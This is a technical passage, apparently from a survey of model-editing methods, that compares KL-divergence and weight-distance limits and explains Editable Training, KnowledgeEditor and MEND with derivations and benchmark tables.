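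Unlike plain fine-tuning, the method also needs the locality data during editing. Mitchell and colleagues call their baseline an "oracle" because it draws on the training set at that stage. The method needs the original model's outputs on that data too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the full output takes about 100 kilobytes per token of text. GPT-J's 6 billion weights take 12 gigabytes at the same precision, so beyond about 120,000 tokens it takes less space to keep the original model and run it alongside the edited one.

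Ikram and colleagues avoided the penalty in CrispEdit partly because fine-tuning with one has to return to the reference examples every time, and these usually far outnumber the edits. CrispEdit measures the curvature on the reference examples once and reuses it. After that measurement, 3,000 edits take six minutes on a single graphics processor.

### Why distance in weights is a poor substitute

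A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose the output for the input $(1,1)$ must rise by 1. Any change $(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$ with $\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 = 1$ makes the correction. On unrelated inputs, let $x_1^2$ average 100 and $x_2^2$ average 1, with no correlation between the two. The expected squared disturbance to unrelated outputs is then

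$$100\,\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2$$

The smallest change in the weights, in both the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms, is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which causes a disturbance of $25 + 0.25 = 25.25$. Minimising the disturbance instead gives about $(0.01, 0.99)$. This change is 40% longer in the $L_2$ norm, but its disturbance is only 0.99 because it barely changes the weight that unrelated inputs use heavily.

Tightening the limit on distance cannot fix this. A successful edit must have a length of at least 0.71, and the only one of exactly that length disturbs the other outputs 25 times more than necessary.

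### When the two kinds of limit agree

For small changes, the KL penalty is itself a kind of distance between weights. Let $\delta = \theta' - \theta$, and let $r(y)$ be the change in the log-probability of output $y$, so that $p_{\theta'}(y) = p_\theta(y)\,e^{r(y)}$. The new probabilities must add up to 1. Replacing $e^r$ by $1 + r + r^2/2$, which is accurate for small $r$, gives

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y)^2$$

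The left side is the negative KL divergence, so the divergence is about half the average squared change in log-probability. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same expression with the edited model as the first argument, so the order of the models makes little difference when the change is small.

The last step is to write $r$ in terms of the weights. For a small move, $r(y) \approx \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top \delta$. Substituting this and averaging over the locality data gives

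$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta'}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. A KL penalty therefore acts like a limit on weight movement, tight in directions that strongly affect the outputs and loose in the others. In the two-weight model, if the output is the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, $F$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then gives half of 25.25 for the first change and half of 0.99 for the second.

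Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal of $F$, so it approximates a function-space constraint with little computation. CrispEdit, by Ikram and colleagues, comes closer to that constraint. It measures lost capability with a Bregman divergence, which for the usual loss on token scores equals the KL divergence from the old outputs to the new ones. In that case, its curvature matrix is the Fisher information.

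The quadratic approximation fails for large changes to confident predictions. Suppose an edit changes the score for a yes-or-no question enough to lower the probability of "yes" from 0.98 to 0.02. The true divergence is 3.7, but the quadratic formula gives only 0.6. A confident model's probabilities barely change when the score moves slightly, so the Fisher information is low, and the formula underestimates the effect of a move large enough to flip the answer. Computing the actual KL divergence after each step detects such a flip, provided the question is in the locality data.

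### The same editor trained with each limit

De Cao and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of the two limits. They trained the same hypernetwork, a network that takes an edit example and produces a weight change, once with an $L_2$ limit on the weights and once with a KL limit on the outputs. The table gives percentages, and paraphrase accuracy is measured on automatically generated paraphrases.

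| | Fact-checking, $L_2$ | Fact-checking, KL | Questions, $L_2$ | Questions, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.10 | 98.80 | 99.10 | 94.65 |
| Retain accuracy | 45.10 | 98.14 | 46.66 | 98.73 |
| Accuracy on paraphrases | 99.01 | 82.69 | 97.16 | 86.50 |
| Performance deterioration | 35.29 | 0.10 | 9.22 | 0.11 |

With the $L_2$ limit, a single edit overturned more than half of the fact-checker's verdicts on unrelated claims. The original model was right 77.1% of the time, so a relative deterioration of 35.29% lowers its accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. The near-perfect score of $L_2$-limited fine-tuning on paraphrases doesn't show that it edits well, because every fact-checking edit reversed a verdict, and an editor that reversed all verdicts would score 100% on both the edit examples and their paraphrases.

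The KL limit lowered accuracy on paraphrases, but De Cao and colleagues recovered most of the loss by including paraphrases in the hypernetwork's training. Paraphrase accuracy in fact-checking then rose to 95.25%, with retain accuracy at 98.55%. The verdicts that still changed were mostly those in which the original model had low confidence.

However, the experiment makes weight limits look weaker than they are in ordinary fine-tuning. In the same tests, the $L_\infty$ method of Zhu and colleagues, applied to all layers, retained 94.07% of fact-checking verdicts and 95.56% of answers to questions. Gradient descent starts at the original weights and stops once the edit works. A hypernetwork trained with only an $L_2$ limit can learn to produce any small weight change that corrects the target answer, and nothing in its training discourages changes that also alter all the other answers.

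### The price in successful edits

The KL penalty has a larger drawback when it is applied during a single edit. The table shows the fine-tuning baselines from the MEND paper. For the GPT models, an edit makes the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten chosen tokens, and drawdown is the rise in perplexity. For the other models, drawdown is the fall in accuracy, given as a fraction.

| Model | Edit success, plain | Edit success, with KL | Drawdown, plain | Drawdown, with KL |
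|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 (82 million weights) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.059 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| BERT-base (110 million) | 0.76 | 0.64 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| BART-base (139 million) | 0.96 | 0.89 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 0.58 | 0.55 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 0.87 | 0.85 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

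The penalty lowered edit success on every model, but on GPT-Neo it also removed 87% of the rise in perplexity. The trade-off was worst on GPT-J, which lost more than half of its edit success for almost no gain in locality, even though its penalty was ten times as strong. In the last four rows, plain fine-tuning had caused no measurable drawdown, so the penalty could not reduce it.

Some of this loss comes from using a penalty at all. In the two-weight model, suppose fine-tuning minimizes the squared error on the edit input plus $\lambda$ times the disturbance. The best compromise raises the output by $1.01/(1.01 + \lambda)$ instead of the full 1. This is 91% of the correction at $\lambda = 0.1$ and only about half at $\lambda = 1$. Noise may also account for some of the loss, since each edit uses one locality example per step, so at most 100 in all. Learned editors can instead use the same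 KL term during training, over many thousands of practice edits, and then need no locality data to make a real correction.

### Protection only where the locality data reach

The penalty is an average over the locality data, so it doesn't count changes that affect only other inputs. Suppose the two-weight model also handles a second kind of input, with the second moments reversed to 1 on the first axis and 100 on the second. If the locality data contain only the first kind, the KL-limited edit is still $(0.01, 0.99)$. This edit causes a disturbance of 98 on the second kind, while the smallest weight change would have caused 25.25 on each kind. Limiting output changes on unrepresentative data can therefore do more damage than simply limiting the weight change.

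Something similar happens in large models. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies editors that protect the directions in which a layer's inputs vary on some reference text, instead of using a KL penalty. Those input statistics are one of the two factors in a common approximation to the Fisher information, so choosing the text means choosing which changes count as large. The usual choice is Wikipedia. After a batch of 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B solved 10.9% of school mathematics problems with Wikipedia as the reference and 79.9% with text that the model had generated itself.

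Kwon and colleagues generate that text by giving the model one random token and letting it continue. Starting from the standard beginning-of-text marker works less well, because the model then tends to produce chat phrases such as "Certainly!". Generation takes about two hours per model. In a separate test on OLMo-2, whose training data are public, a sample of the real pretraining mixture also preserved mathematics and coding ability better than Wikipedia did, with a modest loss of edit quality. Self-generated text often did better still, which they attribute to later training that had moved the model away from its pretraining data.

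Even broad locality data, if sampled at random, seldom include inputs that are closely related to an edit but should be unaffected by it, so the model's outputs on those inputs can still change. Mitchell and colleagues suggest choosing harder locality examples, which requires anticipating the errors each edit is likely to cause.

With the right data, a small divergence does give a guarantee. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the average score on an old task can change by at most

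$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and $\bar{D}$ is the mean divergence per token on that task. The average must run over answers from the old model. If answers count as right or wrong, a divergence of 0.002 per token limits the change to 10 percentage points for 10-token answers, but to 71 points for 500-token answers. The same paper notes that a penalty measured on the new task's data prevents forgetting only if those data are close enough to the old.

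### Does the change in outputs predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report that forgetting can be predicted without the old data. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even and to classify pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone in many ways. The KL divergence from the original to the fine-tuned model, measured only on digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The sum of weight changes explained 34%, and weight changes weighted by Fisher information explained 58%. In language models with 3 billion weights, the divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

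They also tested the idea by choosing which labels to train on. The digit task accepts any even label for an even digit, so there are many correct ways to label the training pictures. Training on the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused the least forgetting of any method they tried.

An edit offers much less of this freedom, because it usually has one right answer. If the original model gives "Andy Burnham" a probability of 0.02, any edit that raises it to 0.9 produces a divergence of at least 2.2 on that question. The divergence on the edit example also isn't always enough to distinguish a good edit from a bad one. In the two-weight model, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.01, 0.99)$ change the output on the edit input by the same amount, but one changes unrelated outputs 25 times as much as the other. The relationship Shenfeld and colleagues found must depend on how training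 usually moves the weights, and they say they cannot yet explain its mechanism.

Later evidence is mixed. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on synthetic news articles and on biomedical documents. On the news articles, larger divergence on the training material correlated with more forgetting of instruction-following and mathematics. On the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations between divergence and forgetting were negative. Each correlation covers only a handful of training methods, so these results weaken the rule but don't refute it.

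A measure that predicts well may not work well as a penalty. Padmanabhan and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on the news with and without a KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of news questions answered correctly and the instruction-following score (IFEval).

| Model | News, plain | News, with KL | IFEval, original | IFEval, plain | IFEval, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.9 | 40.1 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 |
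| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1 | 33.7 | 85.3 | 68.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 44.6 | 37.4 | 72.7 | 64.4 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 | 30.8 | 85.5 | 75.5 | 77.8 |

Only the smallest model recovered most of its lost ability, and it learned much less of the news. In reinforcement learning, too, Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports no large drop in performance without the penalty.

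Padmanabhan and colleagues got better results by making KL divergence the main objective. They show the original model the beginning of a document and record its probabilities for a later sentence. They then train the new model to give the same probabilities without seeing the beginning. Because the training targets come from the original model, the new model can learn the document with a smaller change to its outputs. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised the news score to 44.2% with an IFEval score of 77.7. Plain fine-tuning with a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting reached 36.3% and 76.7. But the method learns from whole documents, so an operator with one corrected answer would first have to write or find a text that explains it.

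## Training for editability: Editable Training and KnowledgeEditor

Learned editors apply the KL penalty in advance, over many practice edits, instead of during a real correction. For each practice edit, the algorithm picks an input and a substitute answer, edits the model, and computes one penalty if the edit failed and another for changes in the model's outputs on locality data. It then discards the edited weights and adjusts the parameters it is training so that later edits go better. This is meta-learning, which is training that improves a learning procedure instead of a single skill.

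Two early methods train different networks. Editable Training, by Sinitsin and colleagues, trains the network that will later need editing, while KnowledgeEditor, by De Cao and colleagues, trains a separate hypernetwork and leaves the original network unchanged during this training.

### How Editable Training works

Editable Training adds two terms to the ordinary training loss $L_{\text{base}}$:

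$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,\max\big(0,\, l_e(\theta')\big) + c_{\text{loc}}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\theta'$ are the weights after a practice edit, and $l_e(\theta') \le 0$ means that the edit succeeded. The second term is therefore zero for a successful edit. The third measures how far the edit shifted the outputs on ordinary inputs. For an image classifier, one training step runs as follows:

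1. Compute the ordinary loss on a batch of labelled images.
2. Pick a training image and give it a random label.
3. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, take gradient steps until the classifier gives that label, up to a maximum of ten. The result is $\theta'$.
4. Compute the second and third terms of the loss.
5. Work out how the total loss depends on $\theta$, going back through every step of the practice edit, and update $\theta$.
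6. Discard $\theta'$.

Step 5 is the expensive one. If the practice edit is a single step, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla l_e(\theta)$, the chain rule gives the gradient of the edit term, for an edit that has not yet succeeded, as

$$\nabla_\theta\, l_e(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha H\big)\,\nabla l_e \big|_{\theta'}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $l_e$ at $\theta$. Ten steps give a product of ten such factors. Software can avoid writing out $H$, but it has to keep the intermediate results of every inner step in memory. The $H$ term matters because it describes how the starting weights affect the direction of the edit. Without it, the edit term would just push the weights towards each practice label, and those labels are random.

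The two-weight model from the previous section shows how training could prepare a network for editing without changing its predictions. Suppose each input has a scaling factor, so that the output is $w_1s_1x_1 + w_2s_2x_2$, and edits change only $w_1$ and $w_2$. A gradient step on the input $(1,1)$ moves each $w_i$ in proportion to $s_i$, so the coefficient $w_is_i$ moves in proportion to $s_i^2$. When both factors are 1, the correction splits evenly between the coefficients and the disturbance to unrelated outputs is 25.25. Lowering $s_1$ to 0.1 and making $w_1$ ten times larger leaves every output unchanged, but the same correction now changes the coefficients by about $(0.01, 0.99)$, and the disturbance falls to 0.99, the lowest possible.

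Sinitsin and colleagues similarly argue that real networks have room for this kind of preparation because they usually have more weights than their task needs. In practice, though, Editable Training does not keep the base model's predictions exactly the same, even before anyone requests an edit, and a large $c_{\text{loc}}$ can make the model less accurate.

### What Editable Training achieved

Sinitsin and colleagues first tested the method with the random-label edits described earlier. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The table gives percentages, and drawdown is the average absolute change in the error rate over all 10,000 test images.

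| Training | Editor | Test error before edits | Drawdown | Edits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient descent, all layers | 6.3 | 3.8 | 98.8 |
| Ordinary | RMSProp, one group of layers | 6.3 | 1.77 | 100 |
| Ordinary | RMSProp with elastic weight consolidation, one group | 6.3 | 1.24 | 98.1 |
| Editable, $c_{\text{loc}} = 0.01$ | RMSProp, one group | 6.31 | 0.86 | 100 |
| Editable, $c_{\text{loc}} = 0.1$ | RMSProp, one group | 7.19 | 0.65 | 100 |

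About 70% of the reduction in drawdown from 3.8 to 0.86 points needed no special training. It came from editing only the third of the network's four main groups of layers and from using RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Elastic weight consolidation, the importance-weighted penalty described earlier, reduced drawdown to 1.24 points, although a few more edits failed. Editable Training achieved the rest but made training about 2.5 times slower. Even then, correcting the label for one picture changed the number of errors on the test set by 86 on average.

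For the much larger ImageNet dataset, Sinitsin and colleagues fine-tuned existing classifiers instead of training new ones. They replaced the ordinary loss with a KL term that kept predictions close to the original model's. When edits changed an existing group of layers in ResNet-18, the method reduced drawdown only from 3.89 to 3.78 points. When edits changed a newly added layer instead, drawdown was 0.57 points, compared with 2.80 for the same added layer trained without the two editing terms.

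The choice of practice edits also mattered. In another ImageNet test, the edits corrected predictions for natural photographs that classifiers almost always get wrong. Drawdown was 0.31 points after practice with random labels, but 0.15 when the practice labels had the same ranks in the model's predictions as the true labels of such photographs. An owner who can guess which mistakes will need fixing can therefore reduce drawdown by practising on similar ones.

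The method also worked for German–English translation. BLEU, a quality score based on overlap with a reference translation, stayed at about 34.8 after Editable Training. The average BLEU loss per edit fell from 0.76 to 0.35, and to 0.17 with a smaller step size.

Memory is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. On distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million weights, Mitchell and colleagues achieved an edit success of 0.93 with it, compared with 0.29 for plain fine-tuning, but they could not run it on models with 2.7 billion weights or more. Their version needs memory for second-order gradients and for a copy of the original model, which is used to keep the predictions from drifting. It also has to train the early layers even when edits will change only the last ones, because the early layers determine which gradients the last ones receive. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues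 (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, put the practical limit at about 100 million weights.

### How KnowledgeEditor produces a weight change

KnowledgeEditor avoids these drawbacks by keeping the base model fixed. Its hypernetwork takes the text of the input, the model's current answer and the desired answer. A small recurrent network processes these token by token in both directions and condenses them into one vector. Other small networks use this vector to compute four vectors and a number for each weight matrix $W$ of the base model.

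If $W$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of length $m$, $c$ and $d$ the vectors of length $n$, and $s$ the number. The change to $W$ is

$$\Delta W = \sigma(s)\left[\big(c\,\mathrm{softmax}(a)^\top\big)\odot \nabla_W L_e \;+\; d\,\mathrm{softmax}(b)^\top\right]$$

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The first term scales the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, the second adds a shift that doesn't depend on the gradient, and $\sigma(s)$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the overall strength.

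Suppose the gradient is $\begin{pmatrix}2 & 3\\ 4 & 1\end{pmatrix}$, $c$ is $(-1, 0)$ and the shares from $a$ are $(0.9, 0.1)$. With no shift and a strength of 0.5, the change is $\begin{pmatrix}-0.9 & -0.15\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$. The editor has blocked the second row completely and the second column almost completely. It cannot block just one entry, because $c$ scales whole rows and $a$ scales whole columns.

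This restriction keeps the hypernetwork to a manageable size. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but the editor computes only 3,073 numbers for it. Even so, the hypernetwork for BERT-base has 54 million weights, about half as many as BERT-base. The gradient supplies much of the information the hypernetwork needs. When De Cao and colleagues left it out, training took about ten times as long on fact-checking and failed on question answering.

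Each training step applies $\Delta W$ to the base model and checks the result. With $\phi$ for the hypernetwork's weights, $P$ for a set containing the edit input and possibly some paraphrases, and $m_{\text{KL}}$ for the permitted divergence, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\sum_{\hat{x} \in P} L(\theta';\hat{x}, y_e) + \lambda\,\big(C_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta') - m_{\text{KL}}\big)$$

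$C_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence on other inputs, estimated from a sample. Only $\phi$ changes during training, so the base model's gradient is a fixed input and the method needs no second derivatives.

De Cao and colleagues tightened the margin $m_{\text{KL}}$ in stages, from 0.001 to 0.00001 for question answering. They chose a constraint partly because the fixed penalty in Editable Training does not guarantee any particular level of locality. Their constraint applies only during training, so it does not guarantee a level of locality for new edits either.

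### Accuracy on small models, and the gain from paraphrases

The table compares KnowledgeEditor with fine-tuning on BERT-base for fact-checking and BART-base for question answering. All figures are percentages, and the paraphrases are automatic.

| Method | Facts: success | Facts: retained | Facts: paraphrases | Questions: success | Questions: retained | Questions: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
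| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100 | 99.4 | 42.2 | 98.7 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 87.0 | 95.6 | 100 | 67.6 | 97.8 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 86.5 |
| KnowledgeEditor trained on paraphrases | 98.5 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 98.6 | 91.2 |
| The same, repeating the update if needed | 100 | 98.5 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 93.5 |

In fact-checking, KnowledgeEditor trained with paraphrases did as well on paraphrases as fine-tuning all layers, and it changed far fewer of the model's other verdicts. In question answering, fine-tuning all layers still did better on paraphrases but was much worse at preserving the model's other answers.

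Paraphrases appear only in the training loss, not in the hypernetwork's input, so an operator who wants to correct the prime minister's name needs to supply only one question. On paraphrases written by people, this extra training gave a smaller gain, from 92.1% to 94.5%.

The paraphrase test was fairly easy. De Cao and colleagues made the paraphrases by translating each input into German and back, then kept only those to which the original model gave the same answer as to the input. For questions, they also used substitute answers that the model already ranked highly. Hase and colleagues found that replacing wrong answers with correct ones is harder than switching between likely answers, so such tests overestimate how well an editor fixes real errors.

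### Failure on larger models and unfamiliar edits

KnowledgeEditor largely failed on models with billions of weights. Mitchell and colleagues measured edit success of 0.95 on BERT-base and 0.98 on BART-base, but 0.00 on GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights), 0.01 on GPT-J (6 billion), 0.03 on T5-XL (2.8 billion) and 0.04 on T5-XXL (11 billion). In *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), Yao, Wang and colleagues got similar results on factual questions, with 3.0% of edits succeeding on T5-XL and 6.6% on GPT-J. Locality in those tests was 96% and 94%, but only because the editor changed almost no answers at all.

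Edit success was just 0.25 on distilGPT-2, which is smaller than BERT-base, so size is not the whole explanation. These edits had to make the model continue a passage with ten chosen tokens, which takes more information than flipping a verdict. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that one set of scaling vectors is not enough for an edit of many tokens, and that text is a poor starting point for computing weight changes. Their own editor, MEND, works directly on the gradient instead.

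*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the direct-rewriting method ROME, shows that KnowledgeEditor's accuracy depends greatly on the edits it practises on during training. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, a KnowledgeEditor trained on Wikipedia passages got 65.5% of edited questions right. When trained on questions of the same kind as the test, it got 92.4% of edited questions and 90.0% of their paraphrases right.

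Training the editor on false statements, such as one that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, in effect taught it to raise the probability of the new answer for everything similar to the edit example. After 99.9% of these edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. But among related subjects that should not have changed, the share for which the true answer was more probable than the false one fell from 78.1% before the edits to 6.9% afterwards.

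KnowledgeEditor was also trained on one edit at a time, which left it poorly suited to making several in a row. Hase and colleagues report that it fails almost completely at this. Even on single edits, they found that ordinary optimisers generally did better than learned ones, contrary to the results of De Cao and colleagues. This may be partly because Hase and colleagues used harder edits. They then retrained KnowledgeEditor on sequences of edits and added locality data about the same subject as each edit. If the edit is "a viper is a vertebrate", one such fact is "a viper is venomous", which the edit should not change. The retrained editor did better than ordinary optimisers on sequences.

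### What the owner of a model needs

| | Editable Training | KnowledgeEditor |
|---|---|---|
| When to prepare | During training, or in extra fine-tuning later | Any time after training |
| Base model before the first edit | Already changed | Unchanged |
| Extra network to keep | None | About half the size of the base model in the original tests |
| Gradients during preparation | Second-order, through the whole network | First-order |
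| Making an edit | A few gradient steps | One gradient and one run of the hypernetwork |

Both methods need a large supply of practice edits and locality data in advance. KnowledgeEditor suits an owner who has already tested a model thoroughly and does not want its predictions to change before the first edit. Editable Training suits someone who is still training a small model and can test the final version.

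Neither Editable Training nor KnowledgeEditor makes sense for a single correction. De Cao and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor's hypernetwork on about 105,000 claims for fact-checking and 244,000 question-answer pairs for question answering. Training on four GPUs took one day for fact-checking and three days for question answering, whereas fine-tuning the base models for those tasks had taken ten minutes and three hours. Once trained, the hypernetwork makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, so training it is worthwhile only for many edits.

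Training hypernetwork editors still takes enough resources to deter researchers, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) left them out of its experiments for this reason. In *EMSEdit*, Li and Wang (2025) attribute much of this demand to the KL term and find that learned editors also perform poorly when training data are scarce.

*MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) keeps the simulated edit but drops the long preparation. It works with direct rewriting, in which an editor chooses the vector that a layer should return and then computes a weight change to produce it. Before making the real edit, MetaKE repeatedly tries out the change on one layer, measures the edit's success and the drift on unrelated prompts, and adjusts the chosen vector. To save time, it uses a simple formula for the last edited layer instead of the full calculation over several layers. In 96 of 100 test edits, the adjustment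 from this formula pointed in broadly the same direction as the exact one.

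## MEND and its successors: learning to transform the gradient

KnowledgeEditor takes an edit as text and converts it into a weight change. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead uses hypernetworks that take the ordinary fine-tuning gradient as input and return an improved version of it. MEND must decompose the gradient first because the gradient of a large weight matrix is far too big to feed into another network whole.

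### Why one example's gradient reduces to two vectors

A linear layer multiplies its input vector $u$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $z = Wu$, or $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}u_j$ entry by entry. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only $z_i$, and raising it slightly raises $z_i$ by $u_j$ times as much. Let $\delta_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$. The vector $\delta$ is the layer's error signal: it gives how the loss would respond to a change in each of the layer's outputs. By the chain rule,

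$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,u_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L = \delta\,u^\top$$

The gradient is therefore an outer product, in which every row is a multiple of $u$. If $u = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1)$, the gradient is $\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1\\ -1 & -2\end{pmatrix}$. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, already computes both vectors, so the decomposition requires no extra computation.

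For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the gradient has 100 million entries, but the two vectors have only 20,000 between them. An editor that used a single linear map from the full gradient to a new pair of vectors would need 2 trillion weights, whereas one that maps the old pair to a new pair through a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers needs 40 million.

A language model applies the layer to every token, so the gradient for a whole sentence is a sum of outer products, one per token. MEND transforms the pair of vectors in each product separately and adds up the resulting outer products. The update can have a rank of 10 or even 100, depending on the length of the text. KnowledgeEditor uses one scaling pattern and one shift for a text of any length.

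The two vectors do different jobs. Subtracting $\alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^\top$ from the weights changes the layer's output for any input $x$ by

$$-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,(\tilde u^\top x)$$

So $\tilde u$ determines which inputs the edit affects, and $\tilde\delta$ determines how their outputs move. Plain gradient descent uses the edit example's own $u$, so the edit also affects every input that overlaps with $u$. In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, the resulting change is $(0.5, 0.5)$. An editor that turns $u$ towards $(0.01, 0.99)$ makes the same correction but disturbs unrelated inputs only about a twenty-fifth as much, without the advance rescaling that Editable Training needs.

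### From a correction to new weights

To make the model answer "Andy Burnham", MEND proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and the wanted answer, storing the input $u$ to each editable layer at each token.
2. Compute the loss $-\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$ and backpropagate it to get $\delta$ at the output of each of these layers.
3. Join $u$ and $\delta$ into one vector $z$ and pass it through the editor network, which returns a new pair, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.
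4. Add up the outer products over the tokens and update the weights:

$$W' = W - \alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde u_t^\top$$

The step size $\alpha$ is itself learned, with one value per layer. There is no further search, so an edit takes a single step.

The editor network is small and has two blocks:

$$h = z + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1z + b) + o_1\big), \qquad g(z) = h + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot U_2V_2h + o_2\big)$$

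The matrices $U$ and $V$ are thin, which creates the bottleneck, and $\sigma$ is a ReLU. Matrices of the same shape share one editor, and only the scales $s$ and offsets $o$ differ from layer to layer. Mitchell and colleagues edited six or eight feed-forward matrices in the last few transformer blocks, so they needed only two editors. Sharing reduced accuracy only slightly. Editing the attention matrices instead worked worse on every large model they tried, and edit success on GPT-J fell from 0.88 to 0.54.

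Training repeats a simulated edit many thousands of times:

1. Draw an edit example $(x_e, y_e)$, a rephrased version $(x'_e, y'_e)$ and an unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$.
2. Make the edit as above, using only $(x_e, y_e)$.
3. Compute the edit loss on the rephrased version and the KL divergence on the unrelated input:

$$L = 0.1\,\big(-\log p_{\theta'}(y'_e \mid x'_e)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

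4. Backpropagate this loss through the edited weights into the editor, update the editor and discard the edit.

The edit loss uses the rephrased version, so an update that fixes only the original wording does not lower the loss. As with KnowledgeEditor, the base model stays fixed during training, so the method needs no second derivatives. Mitchell and colleagues trained the editors in less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion weights.

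### Starting from the ordinary gradient

Mitchell and colleagues start $U_1$ and $U_2$ at zero, so both blocks initially add nothing to their input. The untrained editor therefore computes $g(z) = z$ and takes an ordinary gradient step, which training only has to improve on. With random initial weights, the editor would scramble the gradient and would first have to relearn what the gradient already contained.

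The other difficulty is that the entries of $u$ and $\delta$ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, which slows training and makes the edits worse. MEND therefore normalises each entry to mean zero and variance one, using averages over the practice edits.

Normalisation and the identity start both matter far more for long edits than for short ones. On distilGPT-2, with its ten-token edits, the full method has an edit success of 0.86 and raises perplexity by 0.225. Without normalisation, success drops to 0.02. Without the identity start, it drops to 0.27 and the rise in perplexity grows to 0.898. On BART-base, where the edits are short questions, removing normalisation or the identity start lowers success only from above 0.99 to 0.97 and 0.94, respectively. Removing either one also makes training take about ten times longer.

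The ablations also show that transforming both factors of the gradient works better than transforming one. On distilGPT-2, an editor that transformed only $u$ reached a success of 0.63, and one that transformed only $\delta$ reached 0.80. Each raised perplexity at least about twice as much as the editor that transformed both.

### What MEND achieved

The table compares MEND with Editable Training. Drawdown is the rise in perplexity for the GPT models and the fall in accuracy, as a fraction, for the others.

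| Model | MEND: edit success | MEND: drawdown | Editable Training: edit success | Editable Training: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 (82 million weights) | 0.86 | 0.225 | 0.93 | 0.094 |
| BERT-base (110 million) | >0.99 | <0.001 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| BART-base (139 million) | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.99 | <0.001 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 0.81 | 0.057 | Too large | |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 0.88 | 0.001 | Too large | |
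| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.88 | 0.031 | Too large | |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 0.89 | <0.001 | Too large | |

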